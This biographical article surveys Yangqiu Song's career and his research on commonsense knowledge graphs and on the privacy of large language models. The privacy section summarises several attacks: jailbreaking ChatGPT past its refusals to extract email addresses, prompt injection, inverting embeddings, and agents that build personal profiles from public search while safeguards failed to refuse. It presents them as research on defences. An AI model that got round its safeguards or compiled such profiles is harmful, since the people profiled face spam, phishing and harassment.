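# Yangqiu Song: Career and Research on Knowledge Graphs, Commonsense Reasoning and AI Privacy

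## Yangqiu Song's career, research group and honours

Yangqiu Song (宋陽秋) is a computer scientist and an associate professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). He works on giving computers explicit knowledge about the world and on the privacy and safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

The work on knowledge is the older of the two. Its main tool is the knowledge graph, a store of facts in which nodes stand for things, concepts or events and labelled links show how they are related. A simple graph might link "Paris" to "France" with the label "capital of". Many of the graphs Song and his students have built instead hold commonsense knowledge, the everyday facts that people rarely state, such as that a hungry person wants to eat.

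Song's work on privacy and safety deals largely with large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The text they process, in training or in use, can include personal data (information about an identifiable person, such as an email address or phone number). Song's group has studied how attackers can extract personal data from AI systems. It has also studied how a program could tell acceptable uses of personal data from unacceptable ones, drawing on social norms and the law. This second question is the main reason Song's work matters to AI safety, because the law provides a standard that neither developers nor their critics wrote.

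### Education and early posts

Song received a BE in July 2003 and a PhD in January 2009, both from Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to HKUST, his PhD is in control science and technology. Song says he interned at IBM Research-China in 2006-2007 and at Google in 2007-2008.

His papers from those years are mostly about machine learning with few labels and have little to do with language. Programs that learn to classify examples usually need people to label many of them first. Semi-supervised learning, Song's early speciality, needs only a few labelled examples and a larger number of unlabelled ones. Song used it to classify music by genre in 2008 and to identify tumour tissue in brain scans in 2009. His closest collaborator was Changshui Zhang, who co-wrote ten of the eleven journal articles from 2007 to 2010 listed by HKUST's mathematics department. Feiping Nie and Shiming Xiang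 each co-wrote seven of them.

Song then held two research jobs in Beijing, as a staff researcher at IBM Research-China (2009-2010) and an associate researcher at Microsoft Research Asia (2010-2012), and turned to text. Shixia Liu was Song's most regular collaborator in this period, though co-authors can't be matched closely to employers because journal articles often appear a year or more after the work. In 2012 Song published TIARA, a system that summarises text by topic and displays the results visually, with Liu, Michelle Zhou, Shimei Pan and others. In a 2015 paper with Shixia Liu, Xueqing Liu and Haixun Wang, Song automatically built a taxonomy, a hierarchy running from broad terms to narrow ones, from keywords. The paper shows an early interest in concepts that continued in the later knowledge graphs.

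Song moved to Hong Kong in 2012 for a year as a postdoctoral researcher at HKUST and a visiting researcher at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI laboratory. Work on Song's articles with Dit-Yan Yeung (2014) and Qiang Yang (2016) probably began during that stay. Both men later supervised a doctoral student jointly with Song.

From 2013 to 2015 Song was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. With Dan Roth, Jiawei Han and others, he published a 2016 article on "world knowledge as indirect supervision", which means using general facts about the world in place of some human labels when a program groups documents by subject. In 2019 he, Roth and colleagues published a method for assigning topics to documents in any language without training examples for the task. The change of field between his doctorate and his work on knowledge graphs is smaller than it looks, because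 he was still trying to make programs learn with less human labelling, now by using stored knowledge.

Song took his first faculty post in 2015, as an assistant professor in the Lane Department of Computer Science and Electrical Engineering at West Virginia University, and stayed for a year. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists his affiliation as HKUST since 2016.

### Present rank and appointments

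As of November 2026, Song is an associate professor in HKUST's Department of Computer Science and Engineering, where he also coordinates the postgraduate programmes. He holds a joint appointment as associate professor in mathematics. An outdated page of HKUST's engineering school still lists him as an assistant professor.

He co-directs the HKUST-WeBank Joint Laboratory and was previously its associate director. HKUST and WeBank, China's first private digital bank, announced the laboratory on 20 May 2019, according to PR Newswire's *HKUST and WeBank Launch First HK-Guangdong Joint Laboratory in Banking* (2019). HKUST lists the laboratory's fields as AI, big data, blockchain, and financial and regulatory technologies. Song has given talks at WeBank on privacy. In 2021 he spoke about building knowledge graphs across several organisations with a mathematical limit on what the result can reveal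 about any one record, and in December 2024 about how AI systems could comply with privacy and safety rules.

Song is also associate director of HKUST's Center for Artificial Intelligence for Law. His collaborator Sirui Han, an assistant professor at HKUST, holds a doctorate in law from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and is working on a second doctorate, in computer science, under Yike Guo and Song. Han expects to finish it in 2027, according to *Sirui Han CV*. Han co-wrote several of the group's 2025 papers on privacy law and AI safeguards. Song's current sponsors include the Hong Kong Mediation and Arbitration Centre, Tencent, and public funders in Hong Kong and mainland China.

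Song's third outside tie was with Amazon, where he was a visiting academic scholar from 2022 to 2026. He worked with A9, the company's search arm, and the team behind Rufus, its AI shopping assistant. The papers from the collaboration are mostly about shoppers' intentions, and they draw on the commonsense graphs because knowing what people want a product for helps in recommending it. Bing Yin, Zheng Li and Xin Liu are regular co-authors. Liu, a former doctoral student of Song's, joined A9 in Palo Alto in 2023.

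Song's grants cover much the same topics as his papers. HKUST lists him as principal investigator of two projects, one on combining knowledge graph construction with large models (October 2025 to October 2026) and one on an "intelligent privacy assistant" for large language model applications (December 2024 to November 2026). He is also one of many co-investigators on a five-year project on AI and robotics for the care of older people, which runs to the end of 2029.

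### The research group

In November 2026, Song listed 28 PhD students in his group, seven of whom had started that autumn, and twelve students working towards an MPhil, a shorter research degree. At least six of the PhD students had first taken an MPhil with him, and a few had a second supervisor. By early 2026, DBLP listed 238 conference papers and 56 journal articles under his name. Students do much of the day-to-day work and are usually listed as first author, with Song last or near the end.

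Song has supervised or co-supervised 17 PhD students who graduated from HKUST. Ten went first to companies, including four to parts of Tencent, and the other seven went to universities. Six of their theses together represent the group's work fairly well.

| Student | PhD | Subject of the thesis | First job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongming Zhang | 2018-2021 | Commonsense reasoning from patterns in which activities, states and events go together | Tencent AI Lab, Seattle |
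| Tianqing Fang | 2019-2024 | Adding new entries to stores of commonsense knowledge and reasoning with them | Tencent AI Lab, Shenzhen |
| Haoran Li | 2020-2024 | Privacy and safety of large language models | Postdoctoral researcher, HKUST |
| Jiaxin Bai | 2020-2025 | Answering complex queries over knowledge graphs and generating logical hypotheses | Postdoctoral researcher, HKUST |
| Qi Hu | 2020-2025 | Learning from graph data while preserving privacy | ByteDance, Shanghai |
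| Weiqi Wang | 2022-2026 | Reasoning that carries over to new cases by way of more general concepts | Tencent Hunyuan, Beijing |

Zhang, Fang and Wang worked on commonsense knowledge roughly in succession. Zhang is first author of the 2022 journal article on ASER, the group's graph of everyday events. Fang co-authored that article and many of Wang's papers. Mutian He, an MPhil student, wrote his 2022 thesis on abstract commonsense knowledge. It has almost the same title as an article that He, Fang, Wang and Song published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024.

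Haoran Li, who began working on leaks from language models as a doctoral student, is the central figure after Song in the group's privacy research. Li was first or second author of all four of the group's 2025 conference papers applying a theory of privacy norms to AI systems. Wenbin Hu and Huihao Jing, who started their PhDs in spring 2025, led two of the four. Li and Song also worked that year with Yulin Chen and Bryan Hooi on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Zirui Wang, who finished an MPhil in 2026, wrote a thesis on testing how well language models judge compliance with the privacy laws of several jurisdictions.

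The group was interested in safety before it published papers on language models, and two theses from 2021 dealt with ways AI systems fail or do harm. Yinghua Zhang, whom Song supervised with Qiang Yang, studied how well models perform on adversarial data, which are inputs altered to cause errors. Nedjma Ousidhoum, whom Song supervised with Yeung, wrote about detecting toxic content in several languages and went on to a postdoctoral post at Cambridge.

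Some graduates have moved into faculty jobs. Ziqian Zeng went straight to an assistant professorship at South China University of Technology in 2021 and still publishes with the group on AI safeguards. Ying Su, who names Song and Tong Zhang as doctoral advisers, wrote a thesis on commonsense knowledge. After a postdoctoral post at the University of Hong Kong, Su became an assistant professor at South China University of Technology in October 2025.

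Song's students have also won many awards. Nineteen have held a Hong Kong PhD Fellowship, the city's competitive doctoral scholarship. Hongming Zhang won a Microsoft Research Asia Fellowship in 2019. In 2025, Haoran Li received a Jockey Club fellowship for early-career researchers, and Jiaxin Bai entered the junior fellowship scheme of Hong Kong's Research Grants Council.

### Awards and editorial work

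Song's own honours are mostly prizes for papers, which he shares with his co-authors. Song lists eleven between 2007 and 2024, and they differ a good deal in weight. Research conferences gave three of them as full awards:

- the best paper award of the data science track at KDD 2017, a leading conference on data mining
- an outstanding paper award at AKBC 2021, a smaller conference on the automatic construction of knowledge bases
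- an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2024, one of the main conferences on language processing

In 2018 a paper of Song's won a grand prize from the review company Yelp as the best in a round of its dataset challenge, a contest for research on data that Yelp releases. Song also received four honourable mentions, at PAKDD 2007 (data mining), IUI 2015 (user interfaces), a workshop of WSDM 2018 (web search) and IEEE VIS 2021 (visualisation). The organisers of KDD 2014 chose a paper of Song's as one of nine for a special journal issue, and in 2024 another was a finalist for the outstanding paper prize of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The last of the eleven honours, a place among Amazon's ten most viewed papers and blog posts of 2024, measures readership.

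HKUST records one award to Song by name, a First-Class Natural Science Award from September 2024, but its entry does not include the awarding body or the work honoured.

Song has been on the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* since July 2016. He joined the board of *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's oldest journals, in spring 2024 and became an associate editor there in January 2025, for a term ending in December 2027. He has also served *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* since April 2020, and was an associate editor of the *IEEE Data Engineering Bulletin* from August 2022 to May 2023. He has guest-edited special issues on knowledge graphs and on federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. At conferences, he has been a track or area chair for subjects including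 knowledge graphs, machine learning and information retrieval. He has chaired most often for information extraction, the task of turning text into structured facts, with three such roles in 2020 and 2021.

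## Knowledge graphs and commonsense reasoning

Most of Song's research since 2016 is based on the idea that a computer understands language better if it can draw on an explicit store of knowledge about concepts and events. For example, someone who tells a chatbot "I am hungry" at one in the afternoon probably wants lunch, but the sentence mentions neither lunch nor a restaurant. Song describes his approach as extracting knowledge from existing resources, building graphs from it and reasoning over the graphs.

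Two earlier lines of research led to this work. At Microsoft Research Asia, Song worked on Probase, a graph of concepts drawn from billions of web pages. Each link in the graph means that one thing is a kind of another, as tea is a kind of beverage. Probase has about 2.7 million concepts and 4.5 million links, and it counts the evidence for each link in the text. A concept can therefore belong to several broader ones, with more evidence for some than for others.

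At Illinois, Song worked on classifying text without labelled examples. The method uses background knowledge to interpret a category's name, such as "sport", and then compares each document with that meaning.

### ASER, a graph of everyday events

Probase mostly covers things and has relatively few entries for what people do or what happens to them. The group built ASER, short for "activities, states, events and their relations", to try to fill that gap. Linguists call activities, states and events "eventualities". "The coffee machine is brewing coffee" describes an activity, "the coffee machine is ready" a state, and "the coffee machine brews a cup of coffee once more" an event. ASER represents each eventuality as a single node.

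Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used grammar rules to extract the nodes in *ASER*. A parser first marks the grammatical links in a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The program then splits the sentence into simple clauses and compares each with 18 patterns, such as subject-verb ("the dog barks") and subject-verb-object ("I love you"). It rejects any match that would cut off a necessary part of the clause, so "I have a book" never becomes "I have". These strict rules discard many usable sentences, so the group compensated by processing a great deal of text.

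A second parser finds the relations between eventualities by looking for connecting words such as "because", "but" and "if". It assigns each relation one of 14 types, including reason, result, contrast and condition. In one film subtitle, "in the meantime" joins "my army will find your boat" to "we could find you suitable accommodations", so ASER records them as simultaneous. The parser scored about 90 out of 100 on relations with a connecting word but at most 43 on relations that the reader has to infer, so Zhang and colleagues left out the inferred ones. A fifteenth link type, co-occurrence, records only that two eventualities appear in the same sentence.

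ASER is based on "higher-order selectional preference". Selectional preference is the tendency of words to occur with some words more than others. For example, "eat" takes "food" as its object far more often than "rock". This preference spans one grammatical link, but preferences can also span two, as the subject of "eat" is more likely to be hungry than tasty. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to whole eventualities, so that being hungry leads to eating more often than the reverse. They treat these frequencies as a form of commonsense knowledge. For example, "dog barks" appears 14,998 times in ASER, while "cat barks" appears six times.

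Such counts can settle what a pronoun refers to. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", "it" could be either animal. The text used to build ASER has 18 cases in which the eater is hungry and one in which the thing eaten is hungry. With "tasty" instead of "hungry", the counts are zero for the eater and seven for the thing eaten. The group had earlier used preferences of this kind to reach 70% accuracy on part of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of such pronoun puzzles.

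ASER also turns counts into probabilities. The probability that eventuality B follows A under a relation T is the weight of that link divided by the total weight of all T links from A:

P(B | A, T) = w(A, T, B) / Σ w(A, T, B′)

This works badly when there is little data. For example, "I have free time" is the only result ASER lists for "I am a programmer", so it gets a probability of 1.

The full ASER graph has 438.6 million distinct eventualities and 648.5 million links. Zhang and colleagues built it from 14.7 billion words and punctuation marks of reviews, news, Wikipedia, Reddit posts, film subtitles and e-books. ATOMIC-2020, a comparable graph written largely by crowd workers, had about 638,000 eventualities. But only 52.9 million of ASER's eventualities occur more than once, and 412 million of its links, nearly two thirds, record only co-occurrence.

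To check quality, the group hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Six workers judged each of 50 random eventualities per pattern, and an eventuality passed if at least four agreed that it fully captured the original meaning. More than 90% passed for every pattern. The relations were correct in about 80% of cases.

To test whether frequency tracks plausibility, the workers also compared eventualities that differed by one word. They judged the more frequent one more plausible in over 70% of pairs. Some exceptions arise because people mention one thing less often than another, as with "I eat avocado" and "I eat apple." When the workers compared a real entry with an altered one that ASER did not contain, they judged the real one more plausible in over 90% of pairs. Presence in the graph is therefore a fairly good sign that an eventuality makes sense, and a better one than its exact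 frequency.

Two later projects converted ASER into more conventional commonsense knowledge. TransOMCS uses ASER's grammatical patterns to produce facts in the format of Open Mind Common Sense, an older collection that ordinary people contributed to. DISCOS uses ASER's discourse relations to produce if-then statements in the style of ATOMIC, a graph in which crowd workers wrote down the causes and consequences of everyday events.

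### Conceptualization

Even a very large graph misses most situations. In *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, He, Fang and colleagues (2022) measured what share of Probase's more common concepts appear in each graph's events. The share was 0.34% for ATOMIC and only 8% for DISCOS, which has about 45 times as many starting events.

People handle a new case by treating it as an example of a familiar kind. In *On the Role of Entity and Event Level Conceptualization in Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) call this conceptualization, which means replacing specific instances with higher-level concepts to form knowledge that also applies in unfamiliar situations.

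The difficulty is choosing the right concept. Suppose a person drinks milk. If the inference is that the person was thirsty, "drinks milk" generalizes to "drinks a beverage", since water or lemonade would also quench thirst. If the inference is that the person wants to grow taller, it generalizes to "consumes a dairy product", which includes yoghurt but not lemonade. The event is the same in both cases, so a program that uses only the event can't determine which concept is right.

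AbstractATOMIC, the graph that He and colleagues built from ATOMIC, deals with this by checking twice. The program first picks out the parts of an event that it could generalize, including the event as a whole. It then proposes concepts for them, some from Probase and the dictionary-like database WordNet, others from a small language model. A second model checks whether each concept fits the sentence. Coca-Cola is both a beverage and a company, for example, but only "beverage" fits a sentence about drinking it. The last check is whether an inference still holds for the more general concept. "Boil water first" usually holds for drinking tea but not for drinking beverages in general, so the graph should keep it only for tea. When a new event arrives, such as someone drinking root beer, the program looks up its concepts and applies their inferences.

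The group trained the checking models on crowd workers' judgments, which show how hard the task is. Workers reached a clear verdict on 92,235 generalized events and accepted only 44% of them, although other workers had proposed the concepts. The finished graph has about 70,000 abstract events and 2.9 million inferences about them. In a hand check of 100 of those inferences, 71% were valid.

The graph helped language models of its time. Adding it to ATOMIC as training data raised the average score of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a model with 435 million parameters, from 71.8% to 73.2% across five commonsense tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored 70.2%, and people scored 91.2%. The 1.4-point gain was modest even then, and these figures are now dated.

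The group then developed tests of abstraction itself. *AbsPyramid* (2023) combines generalizations about things and events in one graph, and Song connects its design to Marvin Minsky's "K-line" theory of memory. *MARS* (2024) tests how well models judge changes to events, the inferences that follow from them and the transitions between situations. RoBERTa-Large, a small model from 2019, scored between 39% and 51% on the three *MARS* tasks without being trained for them; random guessing gives 50%.

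### Shopping intentions

*FolkScope* (2022) applied the same methods to online shopping, where shops know what people buy but usually not why. A language model first generates possible reasons for shoppers' behaviour, using prompts based on the relations in ConceptNet, an established commonsense graph. People rate a sample of them for how plausible and typical they are. Models trained on those ratings then score the rest, and the program groups the best ones under more general concepts.

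FolkScope was an early change of method for the group because it takes knowledge from a language model and uses human judgment to filter it, whereas ASER extracts knowledge that people have written down. Amazon later extended FolkScope into a system called COSMO. Song's group has since built another intention graph from Amazon shopping data. It has 351 million links and also connects intentions to one another, so that a program can predict what a shopper will want next.

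### AutoSchemaKG

Traditional knowledge graphs need a schema, a list of the permitted types of things and relations, which experts draw up in advance. A medical schema might allow only "drug", "disease" and "treats". *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) removed that step by having a language model write the schema after reading the text.

The model, Llama 3 8B, goes through each piece of text three times, extracting relations first between entities (people, places and things), then between entities and events, and finally between events. It then writes at least three phrases for every entity, event and relation, naming its type at different levels of generality, and these phrases become the schema. For an entity, the program can also show the model some neighbouring nodes as context. This is again conceptualization, but done by prompting a general-purpose model, whereas AbstractATOMIC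 needed its own trained checkers. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) uses AutoSchemaKG as its leading example of a trend towards schemas that develop during extraction.

Bai and colleagues built one graph from Wikipedia, one from abstracts of academic papers, and one from a 3% sample of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The work took about 78,400 GPU hours. The Common Crawl graph has 937 million nodes and 5.96 billion links, though about 70% of the links only attach a node or relation to a concept.

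Bai, Fan and colleagues (2026) report 92% agreement with human-made schemas in the version published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, compared with 95% in the abstract of the 2025 preprint. Both figures measure similarity of meaning, so a different word for the same type can count as a match. The group also reports that over 95% of the extracted relations were correct, but it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check them, whereas people checked ASER's.

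In one experiment, a graph containing only entities lost much of the information in a text, which supports Song's long-standing emphasis on events. The group had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about passages from each source, then had Llama 3 8B answer them with different kinds of help. On the Wikipedia questions, it scored 46% with no help and 65% with the relations between entities. With the event relations it scored 93%, close to the 99% it reached with the original passage.

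The main test was question answering that requires facts from several documents. Bai and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer 1,000 questions from each of three standard sets. The scores below, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. BM25 is a classic keyword search, and NV-Embed-v2 finds passages by similarity of meaning. HippoRAG2 is a rival system that builds its own graph and searches it. The last two rows use its search method on AutoSchemaKG's graph.

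| Help given to the model | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| BM25 | 28.8 | 51.2 | 63.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 75.3 |
| HippoRAG2 with its own graph | 48.6 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| AutoSchemaKG, entities only | 47.2 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| AutoSchemaKG, full graph | 47.3 | 73.9 | 78.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 12-18% is over BM25 and Contriever, an older search method. AutoSchemaKG leads HippoRAG2 by almost three points on two datasets and trails it slightly on the third. It also falls slightly behind on HotpotQA when only exact answers count. However, AutoSchemaKG built its graph with a much smaller model, which had 8 billion parameters compared with 70 billion for HippoRAG2's.

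The last two rows support Song's thesis less. Events and concepts, the parts of the graph that most distinguish his work, add less than one point on every set. HippoRAG2 can also retrieve the original passages, which may make up for what the entities leave out.

### Do language models still need graphs?

Language models may have made such graphs unnecessary. A model trained on much of the web has learned that hungry people eat, and it can search for facts it lacks. In 2022, He and colleagues countered that models learn from words that occur together and so pick up superficial links. They cited COMET, a commonsense model that connected the cause of chickenpox with chickens. But COMET was built on models such as GPT-2, so its mistakes are not evidence about current systems.

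AutoSchemaKG is a fairer test because Bai and colleagues asked whether a graph helps even when it is built from the kind of text that models train on. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions in knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, history and medicine. The model averaged 72.1% unaided and between 72.2% and 73.3% with the new graphs. Its average fell to between 69.6% and 71.2% when it searched the same sources as plain text. Law improved most, from 66.9% to 70.9% with the best graph. In a separate test of spotting factual errors, the Wikipedia graph did about as well (56.4%) as a keyword search of Wikipedia (56.2%).

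The graphs helped a small model slightly. Larger models already encode more knowledge, so they would probably improve less.

*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tests reasoning more than knowledge of facts. It takes pronoun puzzles that models could already solve and changes the characters so that word associations point to the wrong answer. In one original puzzle, a man couldn't lift his son "because he was so weak". In the new version, a bodybuilder can't lift a frail senior for the same reason. The lifter is still the weak one, but "weak" is now more closely associated with "frail senior".

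The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 86% on the original puzzles but 54% on the human-written variants, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. After seeing one worked example, it scored 92% on the originals and 76% on the variants. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74% to 61% without an example. The variants were made deliberately hard by choosing characters that had fooled an older model, Flan-T5.

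Their remedy was to have the model abstract first, replacing the bodybuilder and the senior with "PersonX" and "PersonY", and only then answer. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 61% to 71% and the smaller Mistral 7B's from 30% to 53%. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 31% to 78%, though a prompt with ready-made explanations did almost as well, at 77%. These results support Song's view that abstraction matters to reasoning, but they are little evidence for the value of knowledge graphs, since the model did the abstracting itself from a prompt.

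All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail. Assuming that they do would be unwise, because GPT-3 had already scored 88% on the original Winograd puzzles, a test designed to resist simple word association.

The stronger case for graphs today is their practical use in helping a model find facts scattered across many documents. On 2WikiMultihopQA, both graph systems beat the best plain-text search by more than nine points. The group's newer work follows this logic. *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to build graphs and rewards it for how useful they are in answering questions, regardless of how well they describe the world.

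Song has changed emphasis too. He now aims to develop agents for knowledge-intensive work. These are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, and one skill he wants them to have is automatic graph construction. He still lists a general schema of human knowledge, covering events, beliefs and intentions, as a research goal, but classes it as "orthogonal/additional" to language models and agents.

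## How language models and graph databases leak personal data

Personal data can leak from an AI system in three main ways. A language model can repeat something it memorized in training. The numbers a model uses to represent a text can reveal the text's contents. And a model connected to a search engine can gather facts about someone that were public but scattered.

Song has worked on all three since 2022, mostly with Haoran Li, and has also studied databases that can predict facts their owners deleted. The systems the group first tested are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but other researchers have since re-tested some of the main findings.

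### Repeating training data

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns in 2023. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) found that the model refused direct requests for contact details, but that users could bypass its safeguards to obtain some email addresses.

A model can produce a correct address without having memorized it. Most of the addresses belonged to employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal email is public, and followed a regular pattern such as first name, dot, surname. A model that has learned the pattern can guess the address from the name. Li and colleagues also tried 100 addresses from outside Enron that appeared less often in the emails, and ChatGPT produced none of them. ChatGPT did reproduce one long Enron email word for word, which is better evidence of memorization.

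Later work supports the caveat, as Luo, Chen and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026). They tested three open models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer the prompt already gave away:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer / length of the answer

The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses when given the text that came just before them in the training data. The average overlap was 0.90 for those addresses and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. The models could also produce correct addresses that were not in their training data, which must have been guesses.

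*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open research models, and concluded that models repeat personal information and that a malicious user can get it without a complex attack.

Researchers favour open models for this work because they can't tell whether an answer was memorized without knowing what the model was trained on. *Hubble* (2025) inserts biographies into the training text of its own models. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so these results don't establish how much personal data the models of late 2026 have memorized.

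### Reading traits and sentences from numbers

Language models convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search system can match a question with a passage that uses different words. An organisation might store or share embeddings, believing that they hide the original text.

Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, showed that a chatbot's internal representations of a conversation can reveal the speakers' personal traits. They trained a chatbot, based on the 2019 model GPT-2, on about 10,900 conversations between people playing characters with traits such as "I am a vegan". They then trained a small second network to predict the speaker's trait, from a list of 4,332, using the chatbot's representation of a single remark. It was right 37.59% of the time, compared with 0.72% for always choosing the most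 common trait. The chatbot had picked up this information while learning to predict the next word, without being trained to recognise traits.

The defence trains the chatbot alongside a mock attacker, a network that tries to guess traits from the chatbot's representations. The training objective has three parts:

L = L_f + λ₁L_kl + λ₂L_mi

L_f is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly. L_kl pushes the mock attacker towards giving every trait the same probability, so that its guesses carry no information. L_mi trains the mock attacker to identify traits and the chatbot to produce representations that make the attacker fail. Li, Song and Fan gave L_kl ten times the weight of L_mi.

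A new attacker, trained after the defence was in place, scored 0.53%, slightly worse than always choosing the most common trait. It gave the same answer about 82% of the time, and that answer, "My favorite color is blue", explains the paper's title. L_kl alone was a much weaker defence, and the attacker scored 14.43% against it. L_mi alone also reduced the score to 0.53%, but the attacker then guessed the same trait nearly every time. This can leak information when there are few options, because an attacker can rule that trait out.

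Li and colleagues understate the harm to the chatbot when they describe it as almost nil. Measures of the replies hardly changed, but perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose by a third, from 14.8 to 19.7. The defence was also weaker against an attacker interested only in broad categories, such as food, jobs and family. In a test with eight categories, including three the defender had never seen, the attack's accuracy fell from 72% to 30%. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 23%.

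The group's next attack, *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023), targeted whole sentences instead of traits. It used a text-generating model to rebuild a sentence from its embedding. Earlier methods had recovered mostly punctuation and words like "the". In one example, the new method recovered "love plants" from all five embedding models it attacked, and "environmental activist" from three.

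In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025), Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues repeated the experiments independently at the University of Amsterdam and got results within about 1-2% of the originals. They also found signs that embeddings can leak sensitive details from the embedding model's training data.

All these attacks require access to the embeddings, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. The risk is greater when organisations store embeddings of private documents in a searchable database, as many AI agents now require.

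### Gathering what is already public

A language model with a search engine can reveal personal data it hasn't memorized. In spring 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether Microsoft's New Bing, which combined ChatGPT with web search, would give out the contact details of university staff. When asked directly, it gave the correct email address for 47 of 50 people and the correct phone number for 24 of 50. It generally found the person's own web page. In one case it decoded an email address that the owner had disguised to prevent automated collection.

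Li and colleagues acknowledge that these details were public, but automation lets someone easily collect them in bulk for spam or phishing, or to harass a particular person. They were more worried about someone combining sources, and cite anonymized records of New York taxi trips, which can reveal where celebrities live and how much they tip.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. An anonymous user posts a conference acceptance email with the name hidden and says it is their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the site displays the user's region. No single post identifies the user, but these details can when combined with the conference's public list of accepted papers.

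People seem to object more to combining personal information than to looking it up. The 60 people surveyed by Chen and colleagues rated profiles pieced together from several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from one, but they disagreed widely on whether looking up public information invades privacy at all. People who publish something for one purpose may expect others not to use it for another, and *Hubble* notes that this expectation extends to the use of public information in training.

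Chen and colleagues also measured how much the technology had advanced since New Bing. They built an agent that starts from a name and an employer, searches repeatedly and updates a profile as it goes. They tested it on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, and people checked the results.

| | Facts found per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
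| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Each profile cost under $3 to build, according to the paper. Researchers have unusually detailed public records, so profiles of most other people would probably be shorter. Still, the agent assembled something close to a biography, which goes well beyond the contact details tested with New Bing in 2023.

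The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that a system Kim and colleagues built in 2025 collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale, and better than older methods can.

Safeguards did little to stop this. Without web access, several of the models Chen and colleagues tested often refused to profile people, but none of the five tested with simple web search refused. Google's Deep Research product, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined every request, yet the same model refused only 3% of the time inside the researchers' agent. A model's refusals therefore depend partly on the product around it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* argues that such misuse will be hard to block because each step looks like harmless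 searching, summarizing or ranking. The models in the profiling study are no longer the leading ones, so the refusal rates may have changed.

### Graph databases that predict deleted facts

Deleting a fact from a graph database may not keep it private if the database can infer it. An ordinary graph database returns only what it stores. A neural graph database represents its contents as embeddings and learns patterns in them, so it can also predict missing links. This is useful because real knowledge graphs are incomplete, but the database can't distinguish a fact that was never recorded from one that was deleted.

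*Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Databases* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award. If a database's owner deletes the record of where Hinton lives, an attacker can still ask where Turing Award winners born after 1940 lived, and then where those born before 1950 lived. A place that appears in both answers could well be his, even though neither question names him.

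Their solution is to have the owner mark some facts as private and train the database to answer badly when a query depends on them. An answer counts as private only if the database can't reach it without a private fact. If another winner is publicly known to live in Toronto, "Toronto" is a safe answer. The training objective is:

L = L_u + βL_p

L_u raises the probability that the database assigns to correct public answers, and L_p lowers the probability it assigns to private facts. The owner chooses β, and a larger value means stronger protection.

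The table shows how often correct answers ranked in the top three for one of the study's three graphs and one of three query methods. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also added random noise, adjusted to do about the same damage to public answers.

| | Public answers | Private answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| Random noise | 15.9% | 21.5% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 15.9% | 10.8% |

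The method is clearly better than noise. It cut the retrieval of private answers by 63%, but it also cut the retrieval of public answers by 27%, a large loss for a database meant to answer questions. A much smaller β kept 97% of the performance on public answers, but it also kept 68% of the performance on private ones.

Protection also varied by type of query. Performance on private answers fell by 92% on average for the simplest queries, but only by 51-60% for queries that find the overlap between sets of answers. The Hinton attack depends on such an overlap. Hu and colleagues chose the private facts at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would protect facts that people consider sensitive.

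The group has since worked on queries that span several organisations' graphs, in *Learning Federated Neural Graph Databases for Answering Complex Queries* (2024).

### Defences and their limits

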